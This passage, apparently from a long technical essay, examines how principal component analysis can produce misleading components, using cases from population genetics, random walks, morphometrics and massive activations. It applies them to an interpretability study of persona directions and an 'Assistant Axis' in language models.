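If similarity falls off smoothly with distance, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, because a slow wave has nearly the same value at neighbouring populations, which covary most. The slowest wave is flat, and centring removes it. On a line instead of a ring, the two ends make the result approximate, and the slowest remaining wave is half a cosine, which falls from one end of the line to the other and is the gradient in PC1. The next is a full cosine, high at both ends and low in the middle, as in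 PC2 of the four villages. On a two-dimensional grid, the first two components are usually gradients at right angles to each other, and the next two look like a saddle and a mound.

Novembre and Stephens checked this with simulations in which neighbouring populations on a 31-by-31 grid exchanged migrants at a constant rate, with no expansion. In all ten runs, PC1 was a gradient across the habitat. Its angle varied between runs, as expected in a square habitat, where the two gradients have about the same variance. Even so, the gradient ran between north-west and south-east in four runs, and about ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs had roughly matching maps for both PC1 and PC2. The runs were independent, so a resemblance between two such maps is weak evidence of a common cause.

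Significance tests don't solve this problem. In another simulation, the researchers sampled 50 individuals from a single row of 100 populations and applied a standard test for the number of meaningful components. Twelve components passed, out of a maximum of 49, although all the structure in the data came from individuals' positions along one line. A component passes if it is larger than random noise would produce, and the waves that come from smooth similarity are easily large enough.

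Novembre and Stephens also found this pattern in real data from greenish warblers, which live in a ring of forest around the Tibetan plateau. The populations that meet in Siberia, at the top of the ring, do not interbreed, so the habitat is in effect a long bent line. In a PCA of 62 markers, PC1 followed position along the line and PC2 followed distance from its middle, so plotting one against the other gave a horseshoe.

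The migrations may still have happened, as *Sines of expansion* (2008), a post on a population genetics blog, points out. It concludes only that PCA maps are a poor tool for judging whether they did. Later evidence supports the spread of farmers. According to *Race, genetics and pseudoscience* (2019), most European genomes are a mixture of at least three groups: early hunter-gatherers, people from the Near East who arrived with farming, and people from north Eurasia who arrived in the Bronze Age. So Cavalli-Sforza's group was right that farmers had spread from the Near East, but the map of PC1 was weak evidence for it, because the map could have looked much the same if they had not.

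The direction of such a gradient can still contain information. In the comments on the blog post, a reader recalls an older argument, which the blogger attributes to Robert Sokal, that Europe's PC1 had to run from south-east to north-west because that is the continent's longest axis. The blogger replies that this holds only if people can move with roughly equal ease in every direction. If there were a strong barrier, PC1 would probably run across it instead. So we can learn from PC1's direction only if we know which direction uniform mixing would have produced.

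### The same waves in time

The argument also applies to distances that aren't geographical, such as distances in time. Brain recordings change smoothly, so moments close together are more alike than moments far apart. Maxwell Shinn (2023) showed that PCA on such recordings can produce "phantom oscillations", components that rise and fall like waves although nothing in the data oscillates. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) add that smoothness in space and time-shifted copies of the same signal have the same effect. They conclude that very different datasets can have similar principal components, which makes it hard to say what any one component means.

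The extreme case is a random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied it because researchers were using PCA to draw the path of a neural network's parameters during training. They proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component number $k$ explains a share of the variance equal to

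$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

PC1 explains about 61% of the walk's variance and PC2 about 15%. The walk's position on component $k$ after $t$ of $n$ steps is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Real walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the prediction closely. The four villages are a small example of the same effect, since each step along the row goes in a new direction.

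This result also applies to plots of a model's persona over a conversation. Suppose a researcher averages the activations within each of 15 turns, runs PCA on the 15 vectors, and plots the path. If each turn's activation were the previous one plus an unrelated random change, the formula for a finite walk would still give PC1 61% of the variance, and the plot would show the model moving steadily along an arc from one side to the other. The researcher could easily mistake this for a change from one character to another.

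Lu and colleagues avoid this problem in their plots of persona drift because they project each turn onto the contrast vector, which they computed from other data. They also average over 100 conversations on each topic, so movement with no preferred direction would mostly cancel out. The difference they found between coding and therapy-like conversations therefore can't be an artifact of this kind, whatever the axis represents.

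A real trend can also produce a dominant PC1. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if a random walk has constant drift, PC1 points along the drift after enough steps. They found that the variances in actual training runs resembled those of a random walk with drift. So we cannot tell from a large share of variance or a smooth arc whether a conversation had a direction. Shuffling the turns would not help, because PCA ignores order and would return the same components. A better check is to compare conversations. If models drift along a common dimension, the PC1s of separate conversations should point in similar directions in activation space, whereas the PC1s of separate random walks would be nearly perpendicular.

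Geneticists have also tried to remove the effect directly. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combines PCA with kriging, a method that models how values at nearby places resemble one another, so that the components no longer account for that resemblance. One could presumably do the same for the turns of a conversation, using time in place of distance.

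### How sample sizes determine PC1

A component also depends on how many samples come from each group. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, explained why by working out what PCA measures in genetic data. Any two copies of a stretch of DNA have a common ancestor at some time in the past, and geneticists call the time back to it the coalescence time. Averaged over the genome, it is short for close relatives and long for members of populations that separated long ago. If $t_{ij}$ is the average time for individuals $i$ and $j$, the expected covariance between them is proportional to

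$$\bar{t}_i + \bar{t}_j - \bar{t} - t_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{t}_i$ is the average of individual $i$'s times with everyone in the sample, and $\bar{t}$ is the average over all pairs.

PCA therefore cannot distinguish two histories that lead to the same average coalescence times. Two populations that split long ago and never met again can produce the same plot as two populations that have always exchanged a few migrants. PCA of role vectors has the same limitation, because the covariances between centred vectors depend only on the distances between the original vectors. If the consultant and ghost vectors are far apart, PCA will return the same result whether the distance comes from the roles' values, sentence length or subject matter.

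The formula also explains the effect of sample sizes. The averages $\bar{t}_i$ and $\bar{t}$ include everyone in the sample, so adding people from one population changes the covariances between all the others. Independently of this, a larger group contributes more to the variance that PCA is fitted to explain.

We can see how much this matters in an example with three families of characters, A, B and C, that are equally different from one another. We place them at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) and ignore differences within each family. If the families make up shares $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ of the list, the variance of the first coordinate is $p_A(1-p_A)$, the covariance of the first two is $-p_Ap_B$, and the other variances and covariances follow the same pattern.

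With equal shares, the covariance matrix has two eigenvalues of 1/3 and one of zero. The top two components each explain 50% of the variance, so PC1 could be any direction in the plane of the three points.

Now let A make up half of the list, and B and C a quarter each. The matrix becomes

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.125 & -0.125 \\ -0.125 & 0.1875 & -0.0625 \\ -0.125 & -0.0625 & 0.1875 \end{pmatrix}$$

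The covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.375 for (2,−1,−1) and 0.25 for (0,1,−1). PC1 therefore separates A from B and C and explains 0.375/0.625, or 60%, of the variance. If A instead makes up 20% of the list and the others 40% each, the eigenvalue of (2,−1,−1) falls to 0.24 and that of (0,1,−1) rises to 0.4, so PC1 separates B from C and explains 62.5% of the variance.

| Shares of A, B, C | What PC1 separates | Variance explained | Positions of A, B, C on PC1 |
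|---|---|---|---|
| equal | undetermined | 50% | undetermined |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | A from B and C | 60% | 0.61, −0.61, −0.61 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | B from C | 62.5% | 0, 0.71, −0.71 |

The characters are the same in every row of this table, yet the second row makes B and C look like the same sort of character, and the third makes A look like a mixture of B and C. When B and C have equal shares, PC1 switches to separating A from the others as soon as A makes up more than a third of the list. At 34%, PC1 explains only 50.5% of the variance, and the near tie with PC2 would be a warning.

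McVean describes the same effects in genetics. In one example, nine populations sit on a square grid and exchange migrants with their neighbours. A plot of the first two components reproduces the grid if the samples are equal in size, but distorts it if they are unequal. He concludes that the only way to avoid this distortion is to draw a more balanced subsample. He also warns that an individual from a third population can land between two others on PC1 without having ancestors from both, as A does in the last row of the table. The same ambiguity applies to the default Assistant, which Lu and colleagues found well inside the range of the roles on PC2 to PC10. It could have a moderate amount of each property, or those contrasts could have nothing to do with it.

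A group's position near the centre of a component has no special meaning. Because the mean is at zero, a group that makes up 80% of a two-group sample lies four times as close to the centre as the group that makes up 20%. Its position reflects how common it is in the sample and is not evidence that it is more typical or older, or that the other group descended from it.

PCA can also miss a real difference when the data are noisy. McVean simulated two recently separated populations, with 80 genomes from one and 20 from the other. PC1 separated the populations with 1,000 markers, but not with 10 or 100. With 10 markers, the genomes still formed random groups on the plot that did not match the populations. For role vectors, the nearest equivalent to using too few markers is averaging over too few responses.

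### Elhaik's critique and the replies

Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, is much harsher on PCA. He reports that its results can be artefacts of the data and that a researcher can easily manipulate them to get a desired outcome. He tested twelve common uses of PCA, using real human data and a toy model in which colours stand in for populations. Anyone can see how alike two colours are, and so whether a plot has placed them correctly. He concludes that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need to be re-evaluated.

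In comments in Ancient Origins' *Conclusions About Ancient Populations May be Drastically Wrong Due to Dodgy Method*, he described one of the human examples, an attempt to find which modern population is genetically closest to Copper Age Europeans. By changing the number of individuals from each population and choosing different subgroups, he obtained four different historical scenarios from the same method. William Amos of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the study, warned in Technology Networks' *Flaws in popular genetic method identified* that a researcher who runs PCA several times will want to select the output that makes the best story.

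The examples are what we would expect from McVean's analysis, and the three families behave in the same way. But the analysis also gives us a reason to think that Elhaik's conclusion goes too far. If we know how components depend on the sample, we can predict the distortion, report the sample sizes and balance them. The results are therefore still usable, at least by people who know about the problem.

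The estimate of 32,000 to 216,000 studies is better read as an indication of how many studies rely on PCA than of how many are wrong. Twelve test cases can show that PCA can mislead, but not how often it has. Many studies use PCA only to spot mislabelled samples, or alongside other methods that would reveal a mistake.

*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, by the GitHub user dshriner, reworks the paper's toy model and separates two steps that PCA users normally treat as one. Eigendecomposition only rotates the data so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated, and dimension reduction then discards some of them. In the three-family example, two components hold all of the variance, so a plot of both shows A, B and C at the corners of an equilateral triangle whatever their shares of the list. The false impressions arise only when we discard the second component and look at PC1 alone. This is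 a good defence of PCA as a rotation, but it doesn't help much with claims about a single dominant component, and in real data the first two components rarely hold all of the variance.

Elhaik also reports that correcting for PCA components worked badly in association studies, which look for genetic variants linked to a disease or another trait. Researchers running these studies need to make sure that a variant isn't merely common in a population that has the trait for other reasons, and they often do so by including the top components in their model. Yao and Ochoa provide independent support for his finding in *Limitations of principal components in quantitative genetic association models for human studies*, which compares this method with linear mixed models, which use the relatedness of every pair of individuals. Mixed models without principal components usually did better, mainly because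 real datasets contain many distant relatives, whose relationships don't fit into a few dimensions. Yao and Ochoa still cite empirical and theoretical work showing that components correspond to ancestry, and they don't conclude that the components are arbitrary.

*Analysis and Application of European Genetic Substructure Using 300 K SNP Information* examined 952 people of European descent at more than 300,000 markers. Their positions on PC1 and PC2 matched their self-reported regional and ethnic origins, which the analysis had not used. PC1 had more than five times the variance of PC2. *The Genetic Structure of the Swedish Population* found that latitude accounts for 54% of the variation in PC1. Longitude alone accounts for 34%, but adds less than one percentage point once latitude is in the model.

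These findings are compatible with those of Novembre and Stephens. Sweden is much longer from north to south than from east to west, so uniform local mixing would produce a gradient in latitude. PC1 correctly indicates roughly where in Sweden a person's ancestors lived, but not whether the gradient came from a migration, a barrier or people marrying their neighbours. PCA reliably recovers which samples resemble each other, provided that the sampling is reasonably even and there are enough markers. Explaining the resemblance requires other evidence, such as the reported origins in the European study.

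### Who chose the 275 roles

Geneticists can compare their samples with a real population, for example by checking whether a dataset has too many Swedes. There is no such reference population for the characters a language model could play, so we can't say that a list of roles has too many consultants or too few ghosts. The main dimension of persona space therefore always depends on the list of roles used to find it.

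In the Assistant Axis study, the researchers developed the list of roles through repeated exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4, a chat model trained to be a helpful assistant. We might expect such a model, when asked for a wide range of characters, to produce many that are close to its own job and a contrasting set of exotic ones. The published extracts fit this expectation. They include evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, researcher, consultant, summarizer, synthesizer, facilitator and moderator, along with exotic roles such as ghost, wraith, eldritch, leviathan and void. "Assistant" is also on the list.

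Near-duplicate roles such as evaluator, examiner and reviewer act like a larger sample from one population. If a share $p$ of the list belongs to one cluster and the rest to another at distance $D$, the contrast between the clusters contributes $p(1-p)D^2$ to the variance. With half of the roles in each cluster, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. If only a tenth of the roles were sober professionals, it would be 0.09, and the same contrast would contribute just over a third as much variance. It might then become PC2 behind some other contrast, even though the model would represent each character exactly as before.

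Something similar may have affected the smaller components. In both Qwen and Llama, the five roles at the collective end of PC2 include swarm, hive and egregore (a sort of group mind), which are three names for nearly the same idea. A list with only one of them would vary less along this contrast, and PC2 might look different.

Agreement between the three models doesn't establish that the leading component reflects a real character dimension, because they all played characters from the same list. The independent simulations by Novembre and Stephens produced similar components because they had the same layout, and a shared list of characters could also make the models' components similar.

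The effect of a smooth gradient is easier to examine. Suppose the roles formed a single continuum from plain to theatrical, with each role most similar to its neighbours. PC1 would put them in order, PC2 would separate the middle from both ends, and a plot of the two would show a horseshoe. The actual PC2 runs from collective to individual in Qwen and Llama, and from informal to systematic in Gemma. Neither looks like a contrast between moderate and extreme characters, which is some evidence that the roles differ in more than one way, although checking the plots for a horseshoe would be a better test.

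### Two vectors for one role

Variance also arises because one role could have two vectors. When a role had enough responses of each kind, Lu and colleagues put both its "fully" vector and its "somewhat" vector into the PCA. In the "somewhat" responses the model still called itself an AI, so for the role of altruist it might be an altruistic AI.

Including many roles in two versions is like including many people twice in a genetic study, once as themselves and once as a mixture of themselves and one particular population. The two versions probably differ in much the same way for all roles, because one speaks as the character and the other as an AI with a touch of the character. Differences between pirates, teachers and ghosts go in many directions, but this shared difference would add up along a single direction, which should lie close to the direction from the role-played characters to the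 default Assistant.

The mix of "somewhat" and "fully" vectors is close to the one that would add the most variance through such an effect. If a share $s$ of the vectors are "somewhat" vectors and each is shifted by a distance $\delta$ towards the Assistant, the shift adds about $s(1-s)\delta^2$ to the variance along that direction. The exact values of $s$ are not in the paper, but the totals set limits. In Gemma, at least 173 roles have both a "somewhat" and a "fully" vector, so each type makes up at least 39% of the 448 vectors. The same calculation gives at least 41% for Qwen and 27% for Llama. So $s(1-s)$ is at least 0.24 in Gemma and Qwen and 0.20 in Llama, compared with a maximum possible value of 0.25.

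Whether this shift matters depends on the size of $\delta$, which is unknown. A shift of twice the standard deviation of the "fully" vectors along the same direction would add 96% to the original variance (0.24 × 2² = 0.96), while a shift of half the standard deviation would add only 6%.

The two kinds of vector may also be unevenly spread across the roles. Without steering, the models often still called themselves AIs when playing roles near the Assistant end, which suggests that professional roles yield "somewhat" vectors more often than fantastical ones do. The contrast between professional and fantastical characters would then overlap with whether the model admits to being an AI, and PC1 could combine the two.

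Some evidence suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The PCA on traits has no such pairs, because each trait contributes only one vector, and its PC1 still has Assistant-like traits at one end. The contrast vector also avoids the problem, because the researchers computed it from the "fully" vectors alone. But its cosine with PC1 is still subject to the problem, because the "somewhat" vectors may have pulled PC1 towards the Assistant.

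Rerunning the PCA with two changes would test this without new responses from the models. The first change is to keep only the "fully" vectors, so that each role appears at most once. The second is to group near-synonyms, such as evaluator, examiner and reviewer, and give each group the same weight as a single role. This can be done by using a weighted mean and multiplying each centred vector by the square root of its weight before running PCA. Making the changes one at a time would show which of them matters. Each rerun can be compared with the original on the direction of PC1, its lead over PC2, the default Assistant's position on it, and its cosine with the contrast vector.

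If PC1 hardly moves and the Assistant stays at one end, then the "somewhat" vectors and the near-duplicates did not cause the result. If the cosine with the contrast vector drops well below 0.71, or if PC1 swaps places with PC2, then the original ranking depended heavily on how the researchers assembled the vectors. The Assistant direction would still exist, and steering along it would still work, but there would be little reason to call it the main dimension of persona space.

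Removing duplicates doesn't settle how many professionals and how many mythical beings a list should have. One approach, suggested by McVean's advice about subsampling, is to sort the roles into broad families, such as professions, mythical beings, social types and collective beings, then draw many smaller lists with different proportions of each and run PCA on every one. This would show the range of proportions over which the Assistant direction comes first, which is more useful to know than its rank on a single list.

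## Biological shape: components computed from group averages

A role vector is an average over a limited number of responses, so it contains random error along with whatever belongs to the character. Biologists who study the shapes of bones have the same problem when they run PCA on the averages of species or populations. In 2019, two companion papers showed that a popular version of the method can produce clearly separated groups from random numbers.

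Morphometrics, the measurement of biological shape, usually starts from landmarks, which are points that an anatomist can find on every specimen, such as where two seams of the skull meet. Researchers record the coordinates of each landmark, then shift, rotate and rescale the specimens until their landmarks match as closely as possible, a procedure named after Procrustes. The next step is often PCA, which Hawks describes in *Human skull shape evolved faster than any of the apes* as a way of looking at the data and not a statistical test.

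These datasets often have more variables than specimens. Each landmark adds two variables in a flat image and three in a scan, and researchers often place many extra points along curves and surfaces. One dataset in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none* (Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf, 2019) has 60 points on each of 45 marmot jaws, or 120 variables for 45 specimens. Role vectors are more extreme, with a few hundred vectors in thousands of dimensions.

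### Between-group PCA

Discriminant analysis, the usual method for separating known groups, needs many more specimens than variables, but between-group PCA does not. Researchers average the specimens in each group, run PCA on the averages, and project the individual specimens onto the components. With $g$ groups there are at most $g-1$ components, because two averages define a line, three define a plane, and so on.

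Persona research uses much the same procedure. The characters are the groups, the responses are the specimens, and the role vectors are the group averages on which researchers run PCA. They complete the procedure when they plot single responses on a persona component. With only two groups, the single component is the line between their averages, which is the contrast vector.

Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, tried the method on data with no structure. He generated 300 random numbers for each of 30 imaginary specimens, all from the same distribution, and arbitrarily split the specimens into three groups of ten. On the plot of the two components, the groups formed tight, widely separated clusters at the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle. Twelve more simulations gave the same triangle, turned or reflected. So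 did randomly regrouping the same 30 specimens.

### Why the groups separate

Suppose that each of $p$ measurements varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that every group has $m$ specimens from the same population. A group's average then has a random error with variance $1/m$ in each measurement. The difference between two averages has variance $2/m$ in each measurement, and adding this up over all $p$ measurements gives a squared distance of $2p/m$. The distance between the averages is therefore about

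$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2p}{m}}$$

Adding measurements increases this distance but not the scatter of the specimens along any one line, which stays at about 1. In Bookstein's example, $d$ is $\sqrt{600/10}$, or 7.7 standard deviations. He gives about four because he measures from the centre of the plot. With only three groups, the two components contain all the differences between the averages, so the plot shows the whole distance. Most of the scatter within the groups lies in the other dimensions, which the plot leaves out.

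Cardini and colleagues express the distortion as the share of the variance on the plot that lies between groups. For random data with more variables than groups, they expect it to be

$$R^2 = \frac{p}{p + g(m-1)}$$

For Bookstein's 30 specimens, this is 300/327, or 92%. In the full space of 300 measurements, the expected share is 2/29, or 7%, which is just the usual effect of sampling error.

The problem is less severe with real measurements because they are correlated. Cardini and colleagues generated random data with the same correlations as real marmot jaws and vervet monkey skulls. The false separation was weaker than with uncorrelated variables, and it was weakest for the jaws, where ten components account for 90% of the variance, compared with 56 for the skulls.

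We can adapt the formula for $d$ to this situation. If the variances along the principal directions within a group are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$, the squared distance between two averages is about $2\sum\lambda_i/m$, and the variance of the specimens along the line between them is about $\sum\lambda_i^2/\sum\lambda_i$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$d^2 \approx \frac{2}{m}\cdot\frac{\left(\sum\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2}$$

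The last fraction is the participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions, which takes the place of $p$.

### Role vectors from ten responses

Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 responses for each role but kept any role vector based on at least ten. The table gives the false separation between two roles at 1,200 and at ten responses, first with noise spread evenly over 5,000 dimensions and then with 40 effective dimensions. The value of 40 is only an illustration, and one would have to measure the real one from the responses within a role.

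| Effective dimensions | 10 responses per role | 1,200 responses per role |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 32 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 2.8 | 0.26 |

These distances are in standard deviations of the responses within a role, along the line between the two averages. At 2.8, about 8% of responses would lie closer to the other role's average, so two sets of responses from the same character could look like two different characters. At 0.26, about 45% would lie closer to the other average, and the two sets would overlap almost completely.

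The design of the Assistant Axis study should make the error smaller than this. Every role answers the same questions, so much of the variation due to the questions cancels when we compare two complete role vectors. It doesn't cancel for a vector made from only a few of the responses.

This matters most for the roles with both a "fully" and a "somewhat" vector. A role could have more than a thousand responses of one kind and only ten of the other. If those ten came mostly from questions that invite a model to talk about itself, their average would partly reflect the questions. If the same questions did this for many roles, they would shift many vectors in the same direction, and including more roles would not average the shift away.

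Bookstein also found that small groups tend to fall at the ends of the components, because their averages have larger errors and lie further from the centre. In a simulation with groups of 40, 10, 7 and 3 specimens, the group of three was at the end of the first component, although all the specimens came from the same distribution. He recommends considering the method only when the smallest group has at least ten specimens. Lu and colleagues used the same minimum, but Bookstein derives it for data with as many specimens as variables and says the requirement is stricter when there are more variables.

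A single noisy vector probably did not create PC1 in the Assistant Axis study. One vector among $N$ contributes its squared distance from the mean, divided by $N$, to the variance. For one vector to match PC1's share by itself, its squared distance would have to be at least 14 times the average in Llama and 78 times in Gemma.

Many smaller errors could still add up if they lie along the same line. If role $i$ has $m_i$ responses with covariance matrix $W_i$, the covariance matrix of $N$ role vectors is, on average, about

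$$C_{\text{observed}} = C_{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{W_i}{m_i}$$

The second term is the contribution of noise. For example, if responses within every role vary mostly in formality, random errors will spread the role vectors along formality too, even if the characters have the same average formality. Researchers can use the responses they already have to estimate this term and its share of the variance along PC1.

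The correlations of more than 0.92 between models are good evidence that the term is small for PC1. Each model generated its own responses, so sampling noise is unlikely to give the same role a high position in all three.

### How large PC1 is in pure noise

Ordinary PCA, without groups, also gives misleading results when there are more variables than items. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes what happens. Suppose that we measure $p$ independent variables, each with variance 1, on $n$ items, and let $y = p/n$. When both numbers are large, the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix lie between

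$$(\sqrt{y}-1)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (\sqrt{y}+1)^2$$

Bookstein illustrates this with 60 specimens and 600 variables. The law predicts eigenvalues from 4.68 to 17.32, and his simulation gave values from 5.07 to 17.18. PC1 had a variance of about 17, even though no direction in the population has a variance above 1. After centring, 60 specimens can vary in only 59 dimensions, so the total variance of about 600 is divided among 59 components, an average of about 10 each.

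These eigenvalues are large compared with the original variances, but PC1 explains only about 3% of the total. For 400 vectors of pure noise in 5,000 dimensions, $y$ is 12.5 and the largest eigenvalue is about 20.6, so PC1 explains 20.6/5,000, or about 0.4% of the variance.

The lowest possible shares for PC1 in the Assistant Axis study, from just under 4% in Llama to 17.5% in Gemma, are far above 0.4%, so the role vectors are not pure noise of this kind. But this is a very easy test to pass. Replacing one of the 400 noise vectors with a copy of another would produce a PC1 that explains about 0.5% of the variance, and the list of roles includes several near-synonyms. Differences in vocabulary or response length would also be enough to exceed 0.4%.

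The result also depends on how many dimensions we assume the noise has. If the 400 vectors varied evenly in only 40 dimensions, the same formula would give PC1 about 4.3% of the variance. Gemma's PC1 would still be well above that. Llama's might not be, since we know only that its share is at least 3.7%. Real activations don't vary evenly in any number of dimensions, so even 4.3% probably understates the share PC1 would get from noise.

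Under this law, false separation is less of a concern when there are hundreds of roles, because their random errors point in many directions and PC1 can capture only a small part of them. With 400 roles and noise in 5,000 dimensions, the typical false gap between two roles along PC1 would be about 2 standard deviations at ten responses per role, compared with 32 along the line between their averages. At 1,200 responses per role, the gap along PC1 would be about 0.2. A study with only three or four characters would not have this protection.

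### What cross-validation fixes

Cardini and Polly (2020) tested a simple remedy in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*. They left out one specimen, computed the group averages and components from the others, and projected the omitted specimen onto those components. They repeated this for every specimen and plotted only the projected positions.

Leaving each specimen out works because it would otherwise contribute to its own group's average. In a group of ten, the specimen, including its random error, makes up a tenth of the average. With 300 variables, this contribution is large enough to pull every specimen towards its own group on the plot.

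Cardini and Polly simulated three groups of 40 specimens with no real differences between them. A test for group differences in the full space gave false positives about 5% of the time, as expected. The same test on the ordinary between-group components gave false positives in 25% to 30% of simulations with four variables and in virtually all of them with 60 or more. With cross-validation, the rate was about 15% to 25%, which is still too high for a significance test, but the plots no longer showed separate groups.

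In other simulations, Cardini and Polly placed three group averages at equal distances along a straight line. As they added variables, the middle group moved off the line on the plot. Cross-validation reduced this distortion but did not remove it, and the distortion was greater when the variables were correlated. Bookstein found a similar distortion with four groups spaced evenly along one real dimension. The first component recovered that dimension, but two more components contained only noise and bent the row of groups into a curve. So a curved arrangement of characters could also come from errors in their averages.

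Bookstein also left out one specimen at a time, and the false triangle hardly changed. This doesn't contradict the remedy, because he plotted the specimens that remained, each of which still contributed to its own group's average, whereas Cardini and Polly plotted the omitted one. Bookstein's version tests whether the picture is stable, which it can be to a high degree even when it is made of noise.

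Later work supports the diagnosis. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis* (2022) found the same false separation in simulations with 300 independent variables and in data modelled on 3D images of faces. The separation became much weaker as the groups grew. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests having at least as many specimens in each group as variables. Even 1,200 responses would be too few in a space of 5,000 dimensions, but they would easily be enough for 40 effective dimensions. *Overcoming the Spurious Groups Problem in Between-Group PCA* provides software that tests whether there are real groups and runs the cross-validation.

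Persona researchers could do the same by computing the components from half of the questions and placing the characters on them using the other half. They should split the data by question rather than by response, because a role's five answers to one question are likely to be similar. The persona drift measurements already avoid this overlap because the contrast vector came from other data.

### A retracted critique of the whole field

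A broader criticism of PCA in the study of bones has held up less well than these simulations. Mohseni and Elhaik (2024), in *Biases of Principal Component Analysis (PCA) in Physical Anthropology Studies*, argued that PCA plots are too unreliable to show how species are related. Elhaik also wrote the critique of PCA in genetics. Mohseni and Elhaik used skull landmarks from six monkey species and removed species, specimens or landmarks to imitate an incomplete fossil record. They reported that the PCA plots changed substantially and that machine-learning classifiers identified the species more accurately than PCA did.

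*eLife* retracted the paper in 2025. In *Retraction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Behrens (2025), reports that Elhaik had been unable to verify the findings and no longer stood by them. Mohseni disagreed with the retraction. The notice does not specify which findings were the problem, so the paper's results should not count as evidence.

Some of the reviewers' comments are still useful because they concern the argument and not the data. A reviewer of Mohseni and Elhaik's first version agreed with its main point but said that the founders of the field already knew it. This reviewer instead saw a crucial weakness in the lack of any formal procedure for choosing landmarks. Persona research has a similar weakness in its choice of characters. Another reviewer called the criticism of PCA valid and important but said that specific cases of misuse did not justify calling tens of thousands of papers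 questionable.

Mohseni and Elhaik replied that the criticism was still needed because PCA remained so popular. Two reviewers then welcomed the revised version, but this was before Elhaik withdrew his support. Even if the results had been sound, the comparison with classifiers would have had little bearing on how well PCA describes variation. A classifier learns from examples labelled by species, while PCA uses no labels and finds only directions of large variance, so it would be surprising if PCA were as good at telling species apart.

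Raskin, Šešelj and colleagues (2026) have since separately tested whether nearby points on a plot indicate close relatives, using humans and their extinct relatives. *Principal Components Analysis Fails to Recover Phylogenetic Structure in Hominins* reports that the method did not recover how they are related. Bryn Mawr College (2026), where two of the researchers work, notes that specialists commonly treat closeness on such plots as a sign of common descent. Two skulls can have similar shapes for other reasons, and two characters that are close together on PC1 might likewise write in a similar way without having similar motives.

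### Size as a real but unwanted component

A component can also be real and easy to reproduce without being the property a researcher is looking for. The usual example in biology is body size. Large animals have longer skulls, teeth and limbs than small ones, so size affects nearly every measurement and easily dominates PC1.

Suppose we measure the lengths of ten bones, on a logarithmic scale, in two species. Overall size has a variance of 1 and affects all ten bones equally, and each bone also varies independently with a variance of 1. The variance along the direction of size is 10 + 1 = 11, because the effects on the ten bones add up. Suppose also that the species differ in their proportions, with five bones relatively longer and five relatively shorter, and that this adds 3 to the variance along that contrast, bringing it to 4. The total variance of the dataset is 23. PC1 is size, with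 48% of the total, and the difference between the species is only PC2, with 17%.

Rescaling the landmarks to a common size does not fully solve this, because shape changes with size, which biologists call allometry. Larger baboons, for example, tend to have longer snouts relative to the rest of the skull. Two large species may therefore lie close together on PC1 even if they are not closely related.

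Response length could have a similar effect in persona research. A role vector averages activations over all the tokens of a response, and activations may change as the response goes on. If the activation along some direction rose steadily from 0 at the first token to 1 at the 400th, a character who writes 100 tokens would average about 0.125 along it, and one who writes 400 would average about 0.5. Their role vectors would differ even if the model produced identical activations for both over the first 100 tokens.

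If analysts and consultants write long explanations while ghosts and tricksters give short answers, response length would correlate with the contrast between professional and fantastical characters. This correlation would probably reappear in other models and in new samples of responses, so neither replication nor cross-validation would expose it.

Bookstein suggests a way to distinguish real influences of this sort from noise. In his simulations, random error produced round clusters, while a real influence that varied within groups stretched the clusters along its own direction. In one simulated dataset, such an influence existed but the groups did not differ. The first component correlated at 0.95 with the influence and correctly showed the groups overlapping, but the second component, which was pure noise, separated them.

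The Assistant Axis passes a version of this check. In conversations where the model had no other assigned role, its position on the contrast vector depended largely on the user's latest message. Something real therefore varies along the axis within what is nominally a single character, but the check can't distinguish between character, style and reply length.

Bookstein recommends estimating any influence that shows up within groups, removing it from the data and repeating the analysis. A persona researcher could use only the first 100 tokens of every response, or fit a line predicting each role vector from the role's average response length and run PCA on the residuals. If PC1 remains after both changes, length is not responsible for it. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because giving short answers may be part of what makes a character curt or secretive, just as large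 size may be part of what distinguishes one species from another. Asking every character for answers of the same length would help separate length from character, since a curt character and a talkative one would then have to differ in some other way.

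## Activation geometry: oversized coordinates and the choice of what to subtract

A dominant PC1 can also come from something unrelated to characters, whereas response length at least varies with the character. In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than the rest, and PC1 mostly aligns with them whatever the text is about. The vector a researcher subtracts before running PCA can also create a dominant component.

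### A dominant PC1 without any characters

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded activations from ten models processing Wikipedia articles. PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance at the middle layer, even though nobody had asked the models to play a character.

The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Early layers write them into the residual stream, where they make later tokens attend to the tokens that have them, largely regardless of the text's content. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few such tokens can contribute more to it than all the others combined.

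The table follows PC1 through Pythia-160M, a small research model with 12 layers. For comparison, Delisle and Tan ran the same text through three untrained copies with random weights.

| Where in Pythia-160M | PC1 in the trained model | PC1 in untrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
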